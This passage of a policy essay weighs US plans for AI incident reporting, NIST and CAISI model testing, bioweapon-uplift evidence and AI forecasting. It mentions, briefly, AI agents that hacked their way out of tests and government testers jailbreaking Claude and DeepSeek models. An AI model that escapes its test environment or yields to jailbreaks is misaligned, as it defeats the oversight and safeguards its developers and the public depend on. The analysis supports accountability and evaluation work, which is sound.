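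Murdick and Baker's plan has no obvious recipient for such a report. The agencies in their plan oversee uses of AI, such as lending or medicine, and an agent in a test has not yet been put to any use. If the agent broke into a bank, existing rules could require the bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours, but the developer would have no matching federal duty. NIST could receive the reports as a neutral party, or Congress could create the semi-independent body that Murdick described in 2023. The technical details might belong in the secure channel. Murdick told the senators that information gathering was urgent but that for systems like Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films, "I think we got some time there". Agents that hack their way out of tests are far from Skynet, but speculative harms can quickly become demonstrated ones.

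### Under-reporting, burden and liability

Companies might not report incidents if reporting is voluntary. Dixon and Frase compared two systems that collected reports of medical errors in New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system was meant for deaths and other severe harm, so different definitions may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Between 2016 and 2021, the highway safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After reporting became mandatory, it received reports of 522 crashes in under two years. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts investigations and the other counts reports, and more of these cars were on the road by then. Even so, the figures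 support Murdick's view that voluntary reporting needs a legal duty to report alongside it.

A legal duty to report AI incidents would create paperwork. Wei and Heim noted that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate one another. AI companies could face similar overlap if each agency wrote its own rule, and small companies would suffer most because they have no compliance department. Murdick and Baker's common format and portal would be a good solution, provided that agencies use them. The Coast Guard's National Response Center already does something similar for spills and other emergencies, taking one report and sending it to the right agencies.

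Liability is harder to deal with. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would add their own records to a shared pool. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, written eight years after he began, McGregor (2026) blamed lawsuits for their reluctance. Engineers need a frank account of what went wrong, but a plaintiff's lawyer would like to show that same account to a jury. He pointed to a March 2026 verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, with about two thousand similar suits waiting.

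To encourage reporting, Murdick proposed amnesty in 2024 and safe harbours in 2025. There is some evidence that such protection works. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cited, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But Murdick and Baker also wanted incident reports to inform liability rules, and companies will be less candid if their reports could shape the rules under which they are later sued.

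Wei and Heim found that few systems succeed at both learning from failures and holding companies accountable, because fear of punishment discourages candour. They suggested separate systems for the two purposes. Murdick's channels could work this way if regulators received mandatory reports and could act on them, while NIST received protected voluntary ones. The protection should cover only the report, so that a person injured in an incident could still sue using her own records and witnesses.

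McGregor advised governments to collect reports of AI security incidents first, because governments already share data on software vulnerabilities and companies mostly accept this practice. That would be easier and less contentious than Daniels and Murdick's plan to start with deaths, property damage and child safety, but it would leave out many of the people incident reporting is supposed to protect.

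### State laws and federal bills

California and New York have passed narrower reporting requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

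Both laws set a deadline, which Murdick's texts do not. They also put the duty on developers, so they suit the case of the escaped agents better than a system organised by sector does. But McGregor wrote that SB 53 covers only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and a breakout that hurt nobody might not qualify. The laws also aren't designed for everyday failures by ordinary companies, such as a hospital's software repeatedly sending sick patients home. Murdick and Baker wanted their system to cover healthcare, employment, education and policing.

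State laws can also produce records that are hard to combine. More than half the states require hospitals to report serious medical errors based on one national list, but Dixon and Frase found that many states had changed the list, which made it difficult to build a national dataset. California and New York already have different deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

Congress had not created a general federal incident reporting scheme by June 2026, when the House was considering two bills. One, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), would direct NIST to set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee. A substitute text from the committee (2026) calls for definitions of nine terms, including "incidents", "accidents" and "hazards". Murdick and Baker had written nearly three years earlier that definitions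 matter. The other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give covered developers seven days to report an incident, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

Another proposal would apply to the Defense Department and its contractors. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, reportable incidents would include any event in which an AI system operates outside its approved guardrails. That definition would cover an escaped agent even if it did no damage, and Murdick and Baker could use it in their threshold.

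The NIST bill resembles the early stages of Murdick and Baker's plan, which involve common definitions and voluntary reports. The seven-day bill resembles the mandatory stage. Murdick and Baker would have done both in that order, so that companies had a tested form before the law required them to use it.

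## Where others disagree and what the evidence shows

Under a reporting law, the government learns what has already gone wrong. Catching problems earlier requires testing AI systems before people rely on them. Murdick wanted the government to be able to do this testing itself. One serious objection is that the job could ruin NIST, the obvious agency for it.

### Should NIST test AI systems or only develop the methods?

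McBride (2024), a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* that NIST owes its influence to a century of keeping politics out of its science. He argued that if NIST judges particular AI systems, companies and campaigners will have a clear incentive to lobby for the results they want. He already saw signs of trouble in March 2024, when NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the AI Safety Institute. They worried about his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. The story relied on anonymous sources and concerned an appointment, so it is weak evidence about how testing AI systems affects an agency.

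McBride thought that NIST should help create the methods and tools for evaluating AI, and that it was probably a good home for the institute, which he did not want to abolish. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, was more critical. In July 2025, he complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to write standards for good evaluations, which companies could then run themselves.

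The best reply is that NIST has judged companies' products for years and kept its reputation. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) gives the example of facial recognition. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms, and since 2017 NIST has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. A low rank can cost a company sales, so developers already have the incentive that McBride worried about. Brookings wanted Congress to make the institute permanent, staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts and let it run similar voluntary tests of the most advanced models.

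The comparison is imperfect because face matching has known correct answers and many chatbot tests don't. Results that depend on judgement are easier to lobby over. But developers lobby over methods too. If a test of medical chatbots counts every refusal to answer as a mistake, cautious models will do badly, and their developers will ask NIST to change the scoring.

Murdick's position is compatible with parts of both views. He and Daniels wanted better methods and government staff who could run tests, but they never insisted that the same agency develop the methods and run the tests.

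#### What the institute has tested

The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, it published results from its pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering skills in biology, hacking and software development. The model had improved in all three areas. Testers also got past its safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publishing this unfavorable finding is modest evidence that the institute could work with developers without flattering them. Its report on OpenAI's o1 appeared on 18 December, 13 days after the full release, so it came too late for the first customers.

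Under its new name, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the evaluation in a letter supporting the government's capacity to evaluate advanced AI. The result suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI, the kind of situation McBride feared. But Brookings reports that Enkrypt AI, a private security firm, had also found one of DeepSeek's models more likely than comparable American ones to produce harmful material, which makes political bias a less likely explanation.

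#### Money and staff

Daniels and Murdick were right to worry in 2024 about the institute's resources. That September, Langevin noted in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* (2024) that seven of ten AI bills recently before a Senate committee would give NIST new work. Meanwhile, 63% of the agency's research buildings failed the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition, and some had leaky roofs and black mould.

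For 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop (2026) reported that even Kratsios told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million but cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to NIST (2026). CAISI could therefore hire more testers while the scientists who develop measurement methods lose funding, the opposite of what McBride and Kratsios had recommended.

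Staffing has also been unstable. Early in 2025, the Trump administration reportedly decided to fire all of NIST's probationary employees, according to Lawfare's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so firing them threatens a new office more than an old one. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described the centre as tiny and without a permanent leader.

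#### Federal testing in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved part of the testing to the intelligence agencies. National security officials will build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The scheme is voluntary and does not require developers to get a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

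This gives the government some of the knowledge Murdick wanted it to have, but the public can see very little of it. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

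CAISI also stopped publishing reports on what leading models can do after officials told it to, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November the administration had asked officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to report informally to a White House office.

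Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into power stations would help attackers. But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the Defense Department, and don't depend on AI developers for money.

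McBride correctly predicted that politics would reach the institute. But the reported pressure came from the White House, and a president can pressure an agency that only writes standards in much the same way, so taking testing away from NIST would not solve the problem. A law that fixed the centre's duties and required it to publish at least a summary of every evaluation would help more. The House bill to write the centre into law would be a natural place for these requirements.

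#### Private auditors and legal rewards

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, Morrison Foerster reported that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law leaves individual verdicts to auditors rather than government testers, which fits Murdick's support for third-party audits. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, so Illinois will still need officials who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

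McBride's objection is much stronger when passing a test brings legal benefits. Under a proposal from Rep. Liccardo's office, CAISI would decide whether a model met the industry's best practices, and passing would protect the developer from some liability under state law. The proposal includes firewalls against political influence, which it would need because a single result could be worth billions of dollars to a company facing thousands of lawsuits.

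In late 2024, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies lobbied lawmakers to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. They may have wanted good tests or expected to influence what the tests would be.

Congress could check whether McBride is right by having CAISI and an independent laboratory test the same models without seeing each other's results, and then publishing both sets. If CAISI were consistently more lenient than the laboratory towards companies that the administration favoured, that would be strong evidence that testing had compromised it.

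### Should the government count harms or test for dangers first?

Murdick and Alstott disagreed in September 2023 about how much chatbots could help someone start a pandemic. Murdick wrote that recent coverage of this risk "may exaggerate the threat". Anyone who wanted to cause harm could already find scientific protocols online, watch videos of basic laboratory techniques and order kits for engineering bacteria. He saw chatbots as a convenient way to collect such information and thought the government should worry more about physical materials, especially custom-made DNA.

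In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) wrote that existing models could already help attackers conceive, design and carry out biological attacks. At the hearing, he said that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain the fissile material, while a virus that can spread uses its victims' cells to copy itself. He argued that information had therefore been one of the last barriers to biological attacks, and that AI was lowering it.

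Two historical examples that Allen gave at the same hearing help explain the disagreement. America's biological weapons programme in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make anthrax and other weapons with only a handful of trained scientists, and failed. Published information clearly wasn't enough for the cult. That supports Murdick if the cult lacked practical skill, which people learn by working in a laboratory, but it supports Alstott if a chatbot can do what an experienced colleague does, such as explain why an experiment failed.

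#### The experiments

Alstott told the senators that RAND was comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, but he couldn't discuss the unfinished results. According to Brookings, a 2024 RAND study found some evidence that the language models of the time helped unskilled attackers no more than the internet alone did. This supported Murdick's view of the threat at the time, but planning an attack on paper is much easier than doing the laboratory work.

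Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with mid-2025 AI models or with the internet only, on tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

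That is the best direct evidence for Murdick's side, but it has important limits. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It tested novices, and someone with a year or two of laboratory training might get more out of a chatbot's advice. The models it used are now more than a year old.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, gives more cause for concern. The company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with existing weapons. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because the model is newer and a company can apply a threshold as a precaution without proof that novices will succeed. Anthropic was also judging its own model. A developer that announces dangerous abilities has to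 pay for stronger safeguards, but it also advertises how powerful its model is. Only an outside body with the skill to test for these abilities can check whether the company is right.

#### What to do first

Murdick's plan to begin with incident reports is sensible for common harms. If a chatbot helps fraudsters, thousands of victims can report it, and officials can measure whether a new rule is working. But a pandemic may give no useful warning, because the first report could come after the virus has spread. For rare and enormous harms, the government has to test AI for dangerous abilities before anyone uses them, as Alstott recommended.

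These jobs compete for resources less than they seem to. An incident system mostly needs lawyers, data analysts and industry specialists, while tests for weapons skills need biologists and secure laboratories. The two can also support each other. If companies had to report serious attempts to get help with a weapon as near misses, through the secure channel that Daniels and Murdick suggested, testers would learn what real attackers ask for.

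Murdick and Alstott also agreed that companies that make DNA to order should screen their orders. The federal guidance of 2010 was voluntary, so these companies did not have to check whether a customer had asked for part of a dangerous virus. Murdick wanted to make screening mandatory for all of them. Alstott suggested screening every sequence longer than 50 base pairs, the units of the genetic code, and checking customers' identities. Screening is useful even if Murdick is right about chatbots, so Congress could require it without first settling that dispute.

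To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models, more people and some participants who have laboratory experience. If many more people succeeded with AI than without it, Alstott's concern would be urgent. But developers release new models faster than researchers can run such a trial and publish the results. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2025 and published the results the next February. The government will probably need quick tests for every major model, with an occasional laboratory trial to check that the quick tests predict what people can do. NIST's November 2026 draft on measuring how much AI helps people with such tasks is a good start.

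### Can public sources reveal what matters?

Murdick wanted analysts to spot important developments early, mostly from public information. Some of his own forecasts turned out badly, so it is unclear whether a government office would do better.

#### Three forecasts

Murdick told the Senate in 2023 that language models seemed less relevant to competition with China than people might think. The Chinese Communist Party controls information tightly, so he thought it was unlikely to prioritise unpredictable chatbots that might discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. He expected the party to put more effort into surveillance, such as software that recognises people by their faces or the way they walk.

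DeepSeek showed by January 2025 that a Chinese company could build a competitive language model and still censor it. Brookings reported that DeepSeek's models matched some leading OpenAI models and refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors reconsidered America's lead. Tim Fist testified to the House that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models and that people had used it more than 800 million times that March. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

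Murdick had changed his emphasis by April 2025, when he and Vogel opened their op-ed by presenting DeepSeek and China's other "AI Tigers" as a challenge for American policy. In his defence, he had written about the Party's priorities, and private companies can succeed without being a Party priority. But he was also wrong to play down the importance of language models to the competition.

Murdick also predicted at the Senate hearing that most AI systems in the next period would work in teams with people and respond to their prompts, without the independence of machines in films. He warned that this forecast should be taken "with a grain of salt". It described the chatbots of 2023 well, but three years later companies were using AI agents, some of which had escaped from their tests.

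Daniels and Murdick's 2024 brief for CSET made the third forecast, suggesting that growth in training compute was slowing. Two months earlier, however, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that compute was still growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch later estimated that xAI had trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with roughly 20 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years before. That put Grok 3 above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a level Alstott had described in 2023 as several times that of any existing system.

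Later evidence supports the brief's related point about better algorithms. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on the final training run for a model comparable to GPT-4o, while OpenAI spent about $100 million training GPT-4. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, but the difference is still large.

#### Do the mistakes weaken the case for monitoring?

Murdick's mistake about China mostly supports the case for monitoring. He seems to have reasoned from the Party's fear of uncensored speech, but public evidence already suggested otherwise. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, opened its Ernie chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, less than three weeks before the hearing. An analyst who tracked product launches, downloads and hiring could have challenged his view at once. Murdick also told the senators that a low priority could jump to the top of the list "next month or in two years",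 and that they should keep watching whatever they set aside.

The mistake about computing is more troubling because it came from monitoring. Daniels and Murdick explained in a note that they relied on CSET's analysis and data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By then, leading developers had become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose how much computing it used for GPT-4. Public data is good for tracking what people publish and sell, but if companies stop publishing figures for their largest models, it can show a slowdown that isn't happening.

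The government can fill part of this gap by requiring reports. Alstott wanted operators to report any computing cluster with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, which would have given analysts a direct check on the supposed slowdown. CAISI also took on some of the monitoring, and by March 2026 it listed tracking the AI competition with China among its main tasks (NIST, 2026).

Three forecasts by one person are too few to show how well an office would do. A better test would be for government analysts to publish forecasts with probabilities and dates, such as a 20% chance that a Chinese model will match the best American one within a year. Others could then count how often the analysts were right and compare them with outside experts. Murdick's "unlikely" and "appears to be slowing" are too vague to score.

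Officials can also choose policies that don't depend on precise forecasts. For example, Murdick told the senators that quantum computers might be 20 years away from breaking today's encryption, but that agencies should start replacing it immediately because the change would take years.
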